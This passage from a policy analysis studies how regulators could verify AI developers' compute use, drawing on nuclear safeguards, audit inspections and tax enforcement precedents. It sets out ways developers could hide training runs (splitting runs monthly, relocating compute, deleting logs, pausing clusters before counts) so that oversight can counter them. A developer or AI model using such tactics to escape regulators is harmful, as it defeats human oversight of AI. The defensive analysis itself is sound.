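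An auditor in Shanghai could not have opened its files without the Chinese government's permission, however large the American fine. The law also gave the government a reason to grant that permission, because it endangered a large group of Chinese companies at once. This is the main difference from the Nuctech case, where the EU put pressure on one company and China responded with a ban.

Finally, the PCAOB wanted a fairly narrow set of records. Auditors have to keep working papers, and an inspector who picks an audit can tell whether its papers are missing. An AI regulator could similarly demand the logs of a declared training run. It would be harder to settle whether a developer had given "complete access" to evidence of undeclared runs, because neither side could list in advance what the inspectors should see.

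The threat may also have driven away some of the companies with the most sensitive records. Two weeks before the agreement, five large state-owned companies, including PetroChina and Sinopec, announced that they would leave the New York Stock Exchange. They cited costs and low trading volumes, but leaving also meant that the PCAOB could not inspect their future audits. An AI developer could similarly leave a market to keep its secrets from a regulator.

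### When a developer would rather leave

Small countries gain leverage by acting together, because a developer will leave a market if complying with a demand would cost it more than the market is worth. If handing over its logs would cost a guilty developer $2 billion, a country where it expects to earn $300 million can't force it to hand them over, but ten such countries together could threaten it with a loss of $3 billion. This is one reason the EU has more leverage than Italy alone.

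A small country can still learn something when a developer leaves its market rather than show its logs. If an honest developer would lose $50 million by showing them in confidence, it should stay in a market worth $300 million. A developer that leaves therefore looks more suspicious, unless its own government has forbidden disclosure or it fears that dozens of other countries will make the same demand.

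Control over market access gives a regulator almost no leverage over a company that doesn't sell in its market. OpenAI and Anthropic don't offer their models in China, so China can't threaten to exclude them. A government with leverage may still hesitate to use it against a company that another powerful government protects. China has promised countermeasures if the EU persists with its investigation of Nuctech, and the Justice Department's letter to France suggests that the United States might also defend its AI developers.

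Open-weight models weaken the threat further. A regulator can order local cloud companies to stop hosting a model, but it can't recall copies that people have already downloaded. The developer may earn little from those copies and so have little to lose. The local companies that run the model have more to lose, but they don't have its training logs.

A model that the developer uses only internally has no sales to block, so the regulator would have to threaten the developer's other products and would need legal authority to do so. The American delisting law is a useful precedent because it threatened companies' access to the stock market to obtain papers that belonged to their auditors. A similar AI law could let a developer sell its public models only if it also gave the regulator access to the records of its internal ones. Such a law would work best in a market the developer depends on.

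## What arms control inspections found and missed

Arms inspectors have dealt for decades with governments that keep the records, control the sites and can refuse entry. They rely mainly on bookkeeping to check declared nuclear material, and compute accounting is modelled on this method. They have needed other evidence to detect hidden weapons programmes, and have sometimes failed to find any.

### Accounting for plutonium

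The IAEA keeps an account for each area of a nuclear plant. At the end of a period, usually a year, it calculates the "material unaccounted for":

material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

Suppose a plant starts the year with 500 kilograms of plutonium, takes in 8,000, ships out 7,900 and measures 590 at the end. Ten kilograms are missing. That is more than the 8 kilograms the IAEA calls a "significant quantity" of plutonium, the approximate amount from which it can't rule out that a state could make a bomb.

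If the plant handles only separate items, such as sealed fuel assemblies, the result should be zero, and the IAEA investigates any other figure. If it handles powders and liquids, a nonzero result is normal, because nobody can measure them exactly and some material sticks to the equipment.

At a large plant, normal measurement error can be much bigger than a significant quantity. Japan designed its plant at Rokkasho to produce eight tonnes of plutonium a year, according to the Center for Public Integrity (2014). An error of 1% would be 80 kilograms, or ten significant quantities, so measurement error alone could explain the missing 10 kilograms in the example.

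*Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran and Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion?* (Lyman 2005) gives a formula for the smallest loss that inspectors can expect to detect. To keep the chance of wrongly accusing an honest plant to at most 5%, inspectors raise an alarm only when the missing amount exceeds 1.645 times the typical error. For a real loss to set off that alarm 95% of the time, it must exceed this threshold by another 1.645 times the error. The smallest detectable loss is therefore 3.29 times the error, or 263 kilograms for a plant that handles 8,000 kilograms a year. In 1990 Marvin Miller of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology calculated a similar figure for Rokkasho, 246 kilograms.

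Discrepancies have taken years to resolve. By 1994 a Japanese fuel factory at Tokai had 69 kilograms of plutonium unaccounted for, much of it stuck inside equipment. The operator resisted opening the equipment until a campaign group publicised the problem, then spent $100 million and more than two years reducing the missing amount to under 10 kilograms.

Bookkeeping helped expose a leak at Britain's Thorp plant in 2005, but not until eight months after the leak began. A broken pipe had spilled liquid containing about 190 kilograms of plutonium. Several safety indicators were malfunctioning, and the plant's accounts gave the first sign of trouble.

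### The same arithmetic for a million chips

An AI regulator would have the same difficulty with a very large developer. The table uses the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP as the significant quantity. Its figures are for chips that run all year at the speed and 40% utilisation used in the earlier compute balance, and for a verifier who can estimate their total computation to within 1%.

| | Plutonium plant | 1 million chips | 20,000 chips |
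|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly total | 8,000 kg | 1.3 × 10²⁸ FLOP | 2.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP |
| Significant quantity | 8 kg | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP |
| 1% error | 80 kg | 1.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
| Smallest loss detected 95% of the time | 263 kg | 4.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 8.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
| The same in significant quantities | 33 | 42 | 0.8 |

With a 1% error, the accounts would work for the developer with 20,000 chips, but for the larger developer they would be about as weak as they are at Rokkasho. Even 1% is optimistic, since a verifier may know a developer's utilisation much less precisely.

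Closing the accounts every month would cut the smallest detectable loss at the larger developer to 3.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is still above the threshold. The developer could also take less than that each month, save the weights and continue the hidden run the next month. Nuclear inspectors worry about the same tactic and call it "protracted diversion".

Chips are easier to account for than the work they do, because they are separate items with serial numbers. If a developer bought 20,000 and an inspector finds 19,000, measurement error cannot explain the missing 1,000. Serial numbers also help detect what nuclear inspectors call "borrowing", in which a state moves material between plants so that inspectors count it twice. The IAEA sometimes inspects several plants at once to prevent this, and an AI inspectorate could do the same with data centres.

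### Iraq's programme next door

Accounting for declared material did not reveal Iraq's weapons programme. Before the 1991 Gulf War, IAEA inspectors visited the Tuwaitha research centre twice a year. Thorne (1992), in *IAEA nuclear inspections in Iraq*, recalls that the areas they inspected made up little more than a quarter of the site. Iraq was secretly working on nuclear weapons elsewhere on the site.

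After Iraq lost the Gulf War, the UN Security Council ordered it to declare its nuclear activities and admit inspectors. The first team reached Tuwaitha in May 1991 and found wrecked buildings that the Iraqis had stripped of equipment. At Tarmiya, which Iraq said was a transformer factory, the inspectors noticed that the electricity supply was far too large for that purpose.

Photographs taken from above then showed Iraqis digging up large discs near Tuwaitha just after the team had left. Experts who had worked on the American bomb programme of the 1940s studied the inspectors' pictures of Tarmiya, and it emerged that the discs were magnets for enriching uranium. (Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235, the isotope that bombs need.)

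The second team asked to enter the military camp where the magnets were. Iraq refused for three days, and by the time the inspectors got in, the magnets were gone. When the inspectors learned where the magnets had been moved, they went there without warning. Guards stopped them at the gate, but two inspectors climbed a water tower and saw a convoy leaving through the back. Two others chased it and photographed nearly a hundred vehicles loaded with the equipment.

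Within days Iraq admitted it had enriched uranium and declared nearly 400 tonnes of natural uranium it had never reported. In September another team seized documents describing work on the bomb itself, and Iraqi officials kept the inspectors in a car park for days to try to get them back.

The surplus electricity at Tarmiya is an encouraging precedent for finding hidden AI clusters by their power use, although the inspectors were already at the site when they noticed it. They also had powers that no regulator has over a company, because Iraq had just lost a war. Even so, they didn't learn everything. Iraq released much more information about its centrifuges and the bomb's explosive parts after Hussein Kamel, who had run its weapons programmes, left the country in August 1995, according to the Federation of American Scientists.

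### The Additional Protocol

The IAEA responded to Iraq's deception by asking states for wider powers. This led to the Additional Protocol of 1997, which each state can choose to add to its existing agreement with the agency. Training material from PNNL, an American government laboratory, also traces the protocol to the agency's experiences in South Africa and North Korea.

Under the protocol, a state tells the IAEA more about its nuclear activities and lets inspectors visit places where it has declared no nuclear material. Inspectors normally give 24 hours' notice, but two hours can be enough for another building on a site they are already visiting. They can look around, examine records and take samples from surfaces. The state can ask for "managed access", which lets it protect commercial secrets as long as inspectors can still check for undeclared work.

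An AI regulator could copy the two-hour rule. An inspector visiting one hall of a data centre could then ask to see the next before anyone had time to reassign the chips. The European Commission would first need an explicit right to enter data centres.

The IAEA already had the right to demand "special inspections" beyond its routine ones, but almost never used it. In *Verifying Nuclear Disarmament*, former inspector Kelley (2023) counts only two minor exceptions in about 50 years, Romania in 1992 and North Korea in 1993, and argues that the agency has in practice forfeited the right. Kelley explains that such a demand could cause a diplomatic crisis. If an AI regulator saves its strongest powers for emergencies, using them will look like an accusation. It could avoid this by making some surprise inspections of every large developer from the start.

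### Physical traces in North Korea and South Africa

In 1992 North Korea told the IAEA that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium in a single operation two years earlier. Inspectors took samples at the plant. One isotope in plutonium decays into americium, so the amount of americium shows how long ago somebody purified the plutonium. The samples pointed to several operations in different years, and the waste did not match the plutonium that North Korea had shown the inspectors.

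This evidence was strong because North Korea could not easily change it, but it didn't show how much plutonium the country had made. To find out, in 1993 the IAEA demanded a special inspection of two suspected waste sites. North Korea refused and announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which it had promised not to build nuclear weapons.

South Africa wanted inspectors to succeed. It had secretly dismantled its seven nuclear devices by 1991, and in 1993 it disclosed them and invited the IAEA to check. The agency compared the enrichment plant's operating records with the uranium that remained, including the waste. The figures did not balance at first, but after further work the agency concluded that what the plant could have produced was consistent with South Africa's declaration.

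Checking the weapons was harder. South Africa had destroyed the devices and most of the records about them, and Kelley's first lesson for future cases is to keep the evidence until inspectors have analysed it. AI developers have even more reason to do so, because an honest developer that deletes old logs and saved weights to free up storage may later be unable to show what its chips were doing.

### Germs leave less evidence

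In 1995 UN inspectors exposed Iraq's biological weapons programme with a calculation much like the one for plutonium. Suppliers' records showed that Iraq had imported about 39 tonnes of growth medium, the nutrient laboratories use to grow bacteria. Iraq said the medium was for hospitals, but its hospitals needed less than 200 kilograms a year, and the inspectors could not find about 17 tonnes of it. In July Iraq admitted producing biological agents, but it admitted putting them into weapons only after Hussein Kamel fled.

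The Iraq case may be the most useful precedent for a regulator looking for hidden chips. The inspectors got the import figures from outside Iraq, and the gap was too large for measurement error to explain. Nvidia's sales records could provide similar outside figures for chips. The inspectors also checked the innocent explanation, that the imports were for hospitals, against a realistic estimate of hospital use. If a developer says its spare chips are serving customers, a verifier could similarly estimate how many chips that would take.

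The Soviet Union hid a much larger biological programme for longer. It had signed a 1972 treaty banning biological weapons, but the treaty did not provide for inspections. Tens of thousands of people worked on the programme, many of them at institutes that appeared to do civilian research. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The government blamed contaminated meat, and American officials who suspected the truth could not prove it.

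Western governments learned the programme's scale only after Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran one of the institutes, defected to Britain in 1989. By then the programme had been running in its modern form for about 15 years. Another senior scientist, Ken Alibek, moved to the United States in 1992 and described much more. Insiders eventually exposed the programme, but its large workforce did not guarantee an early report. AI engineers in democracies can speak and change jobs much more freely, so each of them should be more likely to report a violation. The Soviet case is a better guide to what might happen in a state that controls its scientists' movements.

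### Iraq in 2003

UN inspectors left Iraq in 1998 and did not return until late 2002. According to an IAEA account published by the Acronym Institute, the agency's only work there in those four years was a yearly check on uranium it had already sealed. Iraq had lied before, and nobody inspected the rest of the country during that time.

After three months of intrusive inspections in Iraq, the IAEA reported in 2003 that it had found "no evidence or plausible indications" of a revived nuclear weapons programme, according to Nuclear Engineering International. The United States and its allies invaded anyway. In 2004 the CIA's investigators also found no evidence of a coordinated effort to restart the programme.

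Suppose a government is 80% sure that a programme exists. If it believes inspectors would find a real programme 90% of the time, a clean result should lower its confidence to about 29%. If it believes they would find one only 10% of the time, its confidence should fall only to 78%. If it attributes every clean result to better hiding, no inspection can disprove its suspicion.

Iraq destroyed many of its chemical and biological weapons in 1991 without inspectors present and without keeping full records. Other governments assumed that Iraq still had the weapons it could not account for, although secret destruction would also have left gaps in the records. An AI regulator that finds unexplained chip-hours could make the same mistake. Before an inspection, it should therefore decide which findings would clear a developer as well as which would count against one.

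### Iran since the strikes

Iran is the most recent case in which inspectors have lost track of material they had already counted. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026) estimates that Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, close to weapons grade, when Israel began bombing its nuclear sites on June 13, 2025. Inspectors had verified all but 8 kilograms of this stockpile, which contained about 265 kilograms of uranium-235, or more than ten significant quantities of 25 kilograms each.

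The United States joined the attacks that month, and the IAEA withdrew its inspectors. Iran has not let them back into the bombed sites. Murphy (2026) reports in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites* that Iran has not said what happened to the uranium. In the quarter before the IAEA board met in November 2026, inspectors visited only the undamaged Bushehr power plant.

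The agency calls this a loss of "continuity of knowledge", as Al-Monitor (2026) explains. Inspectors rely on earlier measurements rather than remeasuring everything at each visit, and they use seals and cameras to show that nobody has moved the material since. Once that monitoring lapses, an old measurement shows only what used to be there. The IAEA's guidelines call for monthly checks on uranium this highly enriched, but by November 2026 the material had gone 17 months without one.

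Inspectors never saw one of Iran's enrichment plants. Iran declared the new plant, at Isfahan, on June 12, 2025, and inspectors planned to visit it on June 13, but the bombing began that day. According to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026), the IAEA said it did not know the plant's exact location or whether it contained nuclear material.

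Iran has told the IAEA that it can't discuss inspections while the American president threatens further attacks, according to the Associated Press's *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026). Iran also objected to an American offer of up to $20 million for information about its programme and stressed that the IAEA must keep what it learns confidential. The United States, Britain, France and Germany call this "stonewalling".

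A country that expects more bombing has a reason to hide its uranium whether or not it plans to build a weapon, so refusing to show it to inspectors is, on its own, weak evidence of a weapons plan. The refusal is still dangerous because the uranium could be anywhere. AI developers, too, will cooperate less if they think inspectors' findings will reach their rivals.

If Iran reopened its sites, inspectors could weigh the uranium again, although they might not be able to tell whether any shortfall came from bombing or concealment. Renewed access would not fill every gap. Iran removed the IAEA's equipment for monitoring centrifuge production in June 2022, and the IAEA (2025) wrote that it would not be able to restore its knowledge of how many centrifuges Iran had made.

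A gap in AI monitoring would be more like the gap in the centrifuge records than the missing uranium. Inspectors could recount the chips, but they could not tell from the chips what had been computed during the gap. The gap could also be short. At 40% utilisation, 1 million chips could perform 10²⁵ operations in about seven hours if they all worked on one run, and 20,000 chips would need about two weeks. Monthly visits would be too infrequent in either case unless meters or recording firmware kept running between them.

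### How similar are chips and uranium?

Nuclear material is easier to recognise than AI training. Uranium and plutonium give off radiation, and a few particles on a cloth can reveal what a plant has processed. Chips used for AI training give off heat and draw electricity, as the chips in any data centre do. However, AI chips are easier to count than plutonium powder, and only a few companies can make the best ones.

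AI inspectors would also have many more places to search than nuclear inspectors do. Iran has declared 22 nuclear facilities, while Parshall estimates that about 235,000 American sites could each hide 16 chips. A regulator concerned only with very large training runs would have far fewer sites to check.

The biggest difference between AI models and nuclear material is that models can be copied. In 1994 the United States moved about 600 kilograms of highly enriched uranium out of Kazakhstan, after which nobody there could use it. If a regulator seizes the chips that trained a forbidden model, the developer may still have copies of the weights in several countries. AI inspectors therefore have to catch a training run while it is under way, or at least before the developer has copied the weights. In this respect AI is closer to biological weapons, since a scientist can grow a new stock of bacteria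 from a small sample.

AI also changes much faster than nuclear weapons. Inspectors still use the 8-kilogram figure they used when Miller criticised their accounts in 1990, because the physics of a bomb hasn't changed. A fixed compute threshold goes out of date within a few years as training methods improve.

Nuclear companies have commercial secrets too, so secrecy does not set AI developers far apart from them. At some enrichment plants, the IAEA makes surprise visits under rules that let inspectors see the centrifuge halls while protecting the technology. AI developers have more to lose, since a thief who copies a model's weights gets the finished product, but inspectors can count chips or read a power meter without seeing the weights.

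Past training leaves no evidence as dependable as the americium in North Korea's plutonium. The traces in a model's weights can help identify the chip or the data, but they don't record how many operations the training took or when it happened. If the developer deletes the weights, these traces disappear. Shavit's recording firmware could provide a substitute, but only for training done after the regulator required the firmware.

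### Is the comparison useful?

In *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, Krawec (2026) examines 24 of the IAEA's tools separately. He sets aside whether to create an "IAEA for AI", an idea people often dismiss because the technologies and institutions are so different. A shared database of public information about AI projects looks easy to set up, because nobody needs the developers' permission. Krawec rates compulsory hardware lists as hard to introduce, since no international body has the power to demand them. A national regulator could get that power from its own legislature, so the lists should be much easier to introduce within one country.

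Harack and colleagues are fairly optimistic even about agreements between states. They judge that nobody could verify rules on data-centre computing today, but that about five years of serious effort would make it possible. They point out that better ways of checking missiles made new treaties possible near the end of the Cold War, including the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles. On this view, the weakness of AI verification today is a reason to invest in it, since governments may reject a treaty solely because they can't check compliance.

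The main argument against relying on the arms control record is that it includes only the programmes that somebody eventually discovered. Nobody can count the ones that stayed hidden, so the record can't provide a detection rate for nuclear weapons, let alone for AI. Inspection conditions also varied widely. Kelley warns against assuming that inspectors who succeeded in South Africa, Iraq and Libya could succeed elsewhere, because South Africa invited them, Iraq had lost a war, and Libya gave up a failing programme after watching the invasion of Iraq.

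The comparison with arms control is more useful for deciding which kinds of evidence to collect than for predicting success. Inspectors made most progress against uncooperative governments when they had evidence the government did not control, such as aerial photographs, suppliers' records, particles on a wall or a defector's testimony. AI regulators can get equivalents of most of these, but not of the particles. They should therefore be more reluctant than nuclear inspectors to allow gaps in a developer's records, and quicker to investigate any that occur.

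## What tax enforcement has shown

Unlike arms inspectors, tax authorities can measure how much income people hide, because they can audit a random sample thoroughly. The amount hidden depends heavily on whether anyone else has reported the same income.

### The Danish experiment

*Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?* (Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues, 2011) describes an experiment with more than 40,000 randomly chosen Danish taxpayers. The tax authority thoroughly audited half of them and did not audit the other half. The next year it sent letters to some employees in both groups, telling some that it would certainly audit them and others that they had a 50% chance of an audit.

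Employers, banks and other third parties had already reported about 95% of income to the tax authority. Taxpayers had left out about 0.3% of that income and roughly 40% of the income that nobody else reported, or about 2% overall. After an audit or a warning letter, people declared more of the income that nobody else reported. They declared hardly any more of the income that third parties reported, because they were already declaring nearly all of it.

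The researchers assigned the audits at random but not the third-party reports, so the comparison could partly reflect differences between, say, plumbers and office workers. But 0.3% is so low that even people who hid other income must have declared most of what their employers and banks had reported. This suggests the chance of getting caught mattered more than honesty.

The IRS's *Tax Gap Projections for Tax Year 2022* (2024) shows the same pattern in the United States. The table shows the share of income that taxpayers misreported. Withholding means that an employer takes tax out of someone's pay and sends it to the government.

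| Who reports the income | Denmark | United States |
|---|---|---|
| A third party that also withholds tax | About 0.3%, with or without withholding | 1% |
| A third party that doesn't withhold tax | | 6% |
| Only or mainly the taxpayer | About 40% | 55% |

The American rates come from tax returns for 2014 to 2016. They are still the latest because the IRS has delayed an update due in autumn 2025 (Johnson, *Delayed IRS Tax Gap Estimates Could Obscure Policy And Staffing Impacts*). The American rates include an estimate of what auditors missed and the Danish rates don't, so comparing rows is more informative than comparing countries.

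The IRS projects that Americans failed to pay $696 billion of their 2022 taxes voluntarily and on time. This "tax gap" includes honest mistakes. *Tax Fraud* (2026), a report by the US government's audit office, GAO, estimates that fraud costs $116 billion to $304 billion a year. An AI regulator comparing two reports should likewise expect some mismatches to be honest mistakes.

### Why a second report works

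Employers report each worker's earnings to the tax authority, which can compare them with the worker's tax return by computer. If nobody else reports the income, the authority has to audit the right person and then find what is missing. Suppose it audits 2% of people and its auditors find hidden income half the time. The chance of detection is then 1%, so by Avenhaus's formula, a fine would have to be $99,000 to deter someone who could gain $1,000. If matching reports raised the chance to 95%, a fine of $53 would be enough.

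The employer also has little reason to lie. It deducts wages from its taxable profit, so understating them would raise its tax bill. An employer and its staff could agree to hide wages and share the savings, but Kleven, Kreiner and Saez (2016), in *Why Can Modern Governments Tax So Much?*, argue that this is hard for a large firm because it needs accurate records to run its business and any one of its employees could reveal the scheme. It is easier for a café owner who pays one waiter in cash, because the business can run without such records and only one employee could reveal the scheme.

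For AI, the cloud company is the closest equivalent of the employer. It already bills each developer for chip-hours, so it could send the regulator the same figures every month. The regulator in the first example would then have known about the 50,000 rented chips before the developer declared anything. Understating those hours would be awkward for the cloud company, because it reports the revenue from them to its investors.

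An employer's wage report gives the tax authority the fact it wants, while a cloud company's report shows only how much computing the developer bought, and the regulator still has to find out what it was used for. Test results are harder still to verify, because often nobody outside the developer has a copy. Unless an outside assessor ran the tests, the regulator has to rely on the developer's own account, as a tax authority does when only the taxpayer reports the income.

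### When the developer owns the data centre

Google is both the developer and the cloud provider for its models, so a report from its cloud business about its AI lab would be little better than Google's own declaration. Tax authorities have had the same problem with the Common Reporting Standard (CRS), an agreement under which more than 100 jurisdictions collect information about foreigners' accounts from banks and other financial firms and send it to the owners' home countries each year.

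Bomare and Collin (2025), in *When Bankers Become Informants*, used leaked records of about 4,500 customers of a bank on the Isle of Man. For 81% of the wealth that residents of participating countries held there, the rules made investment advisers, trust managers and similar firms responsible for reporting instead of the bank. Some of these firms had only a few owners, and the customer could in effect be reporting on himself.

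Foreign tax authorities probably received the bank's reports on only half of the remaining 19%, or less than a tenth of the total. Exemptions, such as one for older company accounts with less than $250,000, accounted for most of the rest. Reporting was close to complete for accounts that people held in their own names. These records come from a single bank, and the other firms may have reported some of the 81%.

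Bomare and Collin propose making banks report every account they maintain, since money-laundering rules already require them to collect most of the information. Similarly, an AI regulator could make data-centre operators report every user of their chips, including their own staff and subsidiaries. But a company like Google, which develops models in its own data centres, would be reporting on itself. For independent evidence, the regulator would have to go to the firms that make Google's chips and supply its electricity, and they can't tell it which model the chips were training. Third-party reports on rented chips would at least give auditors more time for developers that own their chips.

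Investment creates a milder conflict of interest. Microsoft has invested in OpenAI, and Amazon and Google have invested in Anthropic, and all three sell computing power to the developers they invested in. Suppose a cloud company owns a quarter of a developer that would gain $500 million from a run if the run stayed hidden. The cloud company's share of that gain is $125 million. If a false report has a 25% chance of being detected, the fine has to exceed $375 million, or the cloud company would profit on average by filing one. A cloud company with no stake would risk the fine only to keep the developer's business.

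### Inferring income from wealth

When a taxpayer has no reliable records, the authority can estimate income indirectly. One method starts with what the person owns:

undeclared income = rise in net worth + spending − declared income − gifts and other untaxed receipts

Suppose a restaurant owner's net worth rises by $300,000 in a year. The owner also spends $80,000, declares $60,000 in income and receives a gift of $20,000. The formula gives $300,000 of undeclared income.

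The US Supreme Court accepted this method in *Holland v. United States* (1954), a criminal case, but warned that it could trap innocent people. Defendants often claim that the money came from cash they saved years earlier. The government therefore has to establish the person's opening net worth with reasonable certainty and follow up plausible explanations. Since 1998, US law has also barred the IRS from using such methods to look for undeclared income unless it already has a reasonable indication that such income exists.

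Compute accounting needs an opening figure too. A developer with a surprisingly capable new model could say that it built the model from weights it had trained before the law took effect. The regulator could make every developer file hashes of its existing models when the law takes effect, so that no developer could later invent an earlier model to explain a new one.

Tax auditors also use physical quantities. They can estimate a laundromat's revenue from its water bill, because each wash uses a fairly predictable amount of water. Electricity use is a less reliable guide to how much computing was done, because the energy a chip needs for one operation varies widely.

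### Making missing records expensive

If a taxpayer's books are inadequate, the IRS can calculate the taxpayer's income by its own method, and a taxpayer who disputes the result generally has to prove it wrong. Courts sometimes estimate a deduction when receipts are missing. In *Cohan v. Commissioner* (1930), a court said such an estimate could weigh against a taxpayer "whose inexactitude is of his own making."

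Under section 982 of the US tax code, the IRS can send a formal request for documents held abroad after its ordinary requests have failed. If the taxpayer doesn't substantially comply within 90 days, the IRS can have a court bar the taxpayer from using those documents in a civil case. A good reason can excuse the delay, but the threat of punishment under a foreign secrecy law doesn't count as one.

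Section 6038A applies to American companies in which a foreign shareholder owns at least 25%. The company has to keep records of its dealings with foreign affiliates, and the affiliates have to let it accept IRS summonses on their behalf. If they refuse, or the IRS doesn't get the records, the IRS can decide for itself what the company's purchases from them cost. Suppose the company sells goods for $100 million and says it paid its foreign parent $90 million for them. The IRS could allow a cost of only $60 million, which would raise the taxable profit from $10 million to $40 million.

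An AI law could combine these rules. In the compute accounting example, the developer had 30.7 million unexplained chip-hours. If it didn't produce its logs within 90 days, the regulator could treat all those hours as one training run of 4.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP and apply the EU's heavier duties. Logs produced later wouldn't count, so the developer could no longer gain time by storing its records abroad.

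The estimate has to be high, because a guilty developer will accept one that is lower than the truth. A high estimate is harsh on an honest company whose government forbids it to hand over its logs, as China did in the Nuctech case. An estimate also does less for an AI regulator than for a tax authority, which can collect the money and close the case. An AI regulator can impose duties and fines based on a compute estimate, but it still doesn't know whether a second model exists or what that model can do.

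### Money moved to havens without treaties

In April 2009 the G20, a group of large economies, threatened tax havens with sanctions unless each signed at least 12 treaties to share bank information. The havens signed more than 300 by the end of the year. *The End of Bank Secrecy?* (Johannesen and Zucman, 2014) measured the effect with confidential data on foreigners' deposits in 13 havens.

A treaty between a haven and, for example, France reduced French deposits in that haven by about 11%. French deposits then rose in havens that had no treaty with France. Johannesen and Zucman recount that the wealth manager of one of France's richest people suggested moving $160 million from Switzerland to Hong Kong, Singapore or Uruguay for this reason. Two years after the campaign began, total deposits across all havens were about the same.

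The target of 12 treaties made it easy to move money out of reach, because a haven could meet it without signing a treaty with most countries. Nearly a third of the treaties signed in 2009 were between two havens. The treaties were also weak, because a government could ask only about a named taxpayer whom it already had grounds to suspect. The United States made 894 requests under its treaties from 2006 to 2010, although a single Swiss bank had admitted having more than 19,000 American clients with undeclared accounts. An AI regulator that can demand documents but doesn't know which data centre to ask about has a similar problem.

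### Automatic reports and their gaps

The United States then stopped relying on requests and passed the Foreign Account Tax Compliance Act (FATCA) in 2010, which requires foreign banks to report their American customers' accounts. A bank that refuses can lose 30% of certain payments from the United States. Studies reviewed in *Cross-Border Tax Evasion after the Common Reporting Standard* (Casi, Spengel and Stage, 2020) found that after FATCA, less money flowed from tax havens into American shares, but more went into property and art, which the law doesn't cover.

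The CRS extended automatic reporting to many more countries, with the first exchanges in 2017. Casi and colleagues found that deposits in havens fell by 11.9% compared with deposits elsewhere after the havens passed the necessary laws. *Hidden Treasures* (Beer, Coelho and Leduc, 2019) estimates that automatic exchange reduced deposits in havens by 25% on average, much more than exchange on request did.

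Some of the money went to places the CRS doesn't cover. The United States never joined, and Casi and colleagues found that foreigners' deposits there rose by 10.9% compared with deposits in other non-haven countries. The CRS also leaves out property. In *Will We Ever Be Able to Track Offshore Wealth?* (2022), Bomare and Le Guern Herry estimate that the CRS drove £16 billion to £19 billion into British property between 2013 and 2016. They suggest that about a quarter of the money that left havens worldwide went into property.

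Automatic information exchange seems to have improved tax compliance considerably, at least in Denmark. *Taxing Capital in a Globalized World* (Boas, Johannesen and colleagues, 2024) estimates that it closed about 70% of the gap in tax on offshore wealth, mostly because people brought their money home. *The Compliance Effects of Automatic Information Exchange*, from the Oxford University Centre for Business Taxation, warns that other countries may benefit less, especially poorer ones that can't process all the reports.

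Even rich countries have struggled to use the data they receive on foreign financial accounts. Boas, Collin and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the coverage of the automatic exchange of information under the CRS*, report that Norway made little use of this data before 2022, partly because it arrived late and didn't always identify the account owner. An AI regulator would need staff and software ready before the first reports arrived.

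### What would be different for AI

A regulator would have far fewer developers to watch than a tax authority has taxpayers, so it could examine each large one individually. But it couldn't measure dishonesty as precisely as the Danes did. If 18% of all developers were violators, a regulator that thoroughly audited 15 chosen at random would still have about a 5% chance of finding no violations.

A regulator could estimate how many undeclared jobs its inspections miss by sending two teams separately to the same developer. Suppose one team finds 12 undeclared jobs and the other finds 10, with 6 on both lists. The second team found half of the first team's 12 jobs, so its 10 are probably about half the total. That suggests about 20 jobs, of which the teams together found 16. This works only if the teams miss jobs for unrelated reasons, and both would probably miss a job that the developer had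 hidden well.

Annual filing works better for bank accounts, which often last for years, than for training runs, which can finish in two months. Even so, Bomare and Collin found that people at risk of being reported were about 3% more likely to close their accounts in the three months before a reporting period began. A developer could similarly stop using a cluster just before its chips were counted. Cloud companies should therefore report the chip-hours each customer used over the whole month, not the number of chips in use on a particular day.

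Tax authorities can compare reports easily because they are all in money. Cloud companies measure computing in chip-hours, while the EU's law uses FLOP, and converting between them depends on the chips' utilisation and the numerical precision of the computation. Both the cloud company and the developer should therefore report chip-hours for each type of chip, so that the regulator can compare their figures before converting them.

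The regulator must also be able to tell when two records concern the same customer. Boas, Collin and colleagues report that Belgium matched all but about 4% of the records on accounts that people held directly. Company accounts are harder to match because companies have no worldwide identification number. A developer that rents through several companies would create the same difficulty.

### How many countries would have to join

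Moving money abroad hid income without changing the tax a person owed. Similarly, a developer that trains a model abroad and sells it in Europe still has duties under the EU's AI Act, but the evidence is harder for regulators to obtain.

Higher prices abroad would hardly discourage relocation. Suppose renting a chip costs $2 an hour at home and $3 in a country that doesn't require reports. Moving the 30.7 million unexplained chip-hours there would cost an extra $31 million, which is small if the run is worth $500 million. Over 90 days, the run would need only about 14,200 chips. To make relocation unprofitable, a coalition would have to include nearly every country where a developer could rent that many chips, or stop the remaining countries from buying them.

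The second approach is much more realistic for chips than it was for bank deposits, because any country can open a bank but few companies can make the best AI chips. FATCA put pressure directly on foreign banks by threatening their American income. Chip-exporting countries could similarly sell only to data centres that report their customers, without first persuading a hundred governments. Huawei could still supply data centres that refused, and chips already sold would remain outside the scheme unless their owners wanted to buy more.

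The coalition would also have to decide whether its own members must report. The United States collects information through FATCA but hasn't adopted the CRS. In *Should the United States Adopt CRS?*, Noked calls this approach one-sided and warns that it could lead to a clash with the EU. Nvidia's tracking requirement has a similar gap, since it covers cloud companies abroad but not American ones. A reporting scheme with the same gap could help the US government see what computing power Chinese developers were renting in Malaysia, but it wouldn't help the EU detect a hidden training run in Texas.
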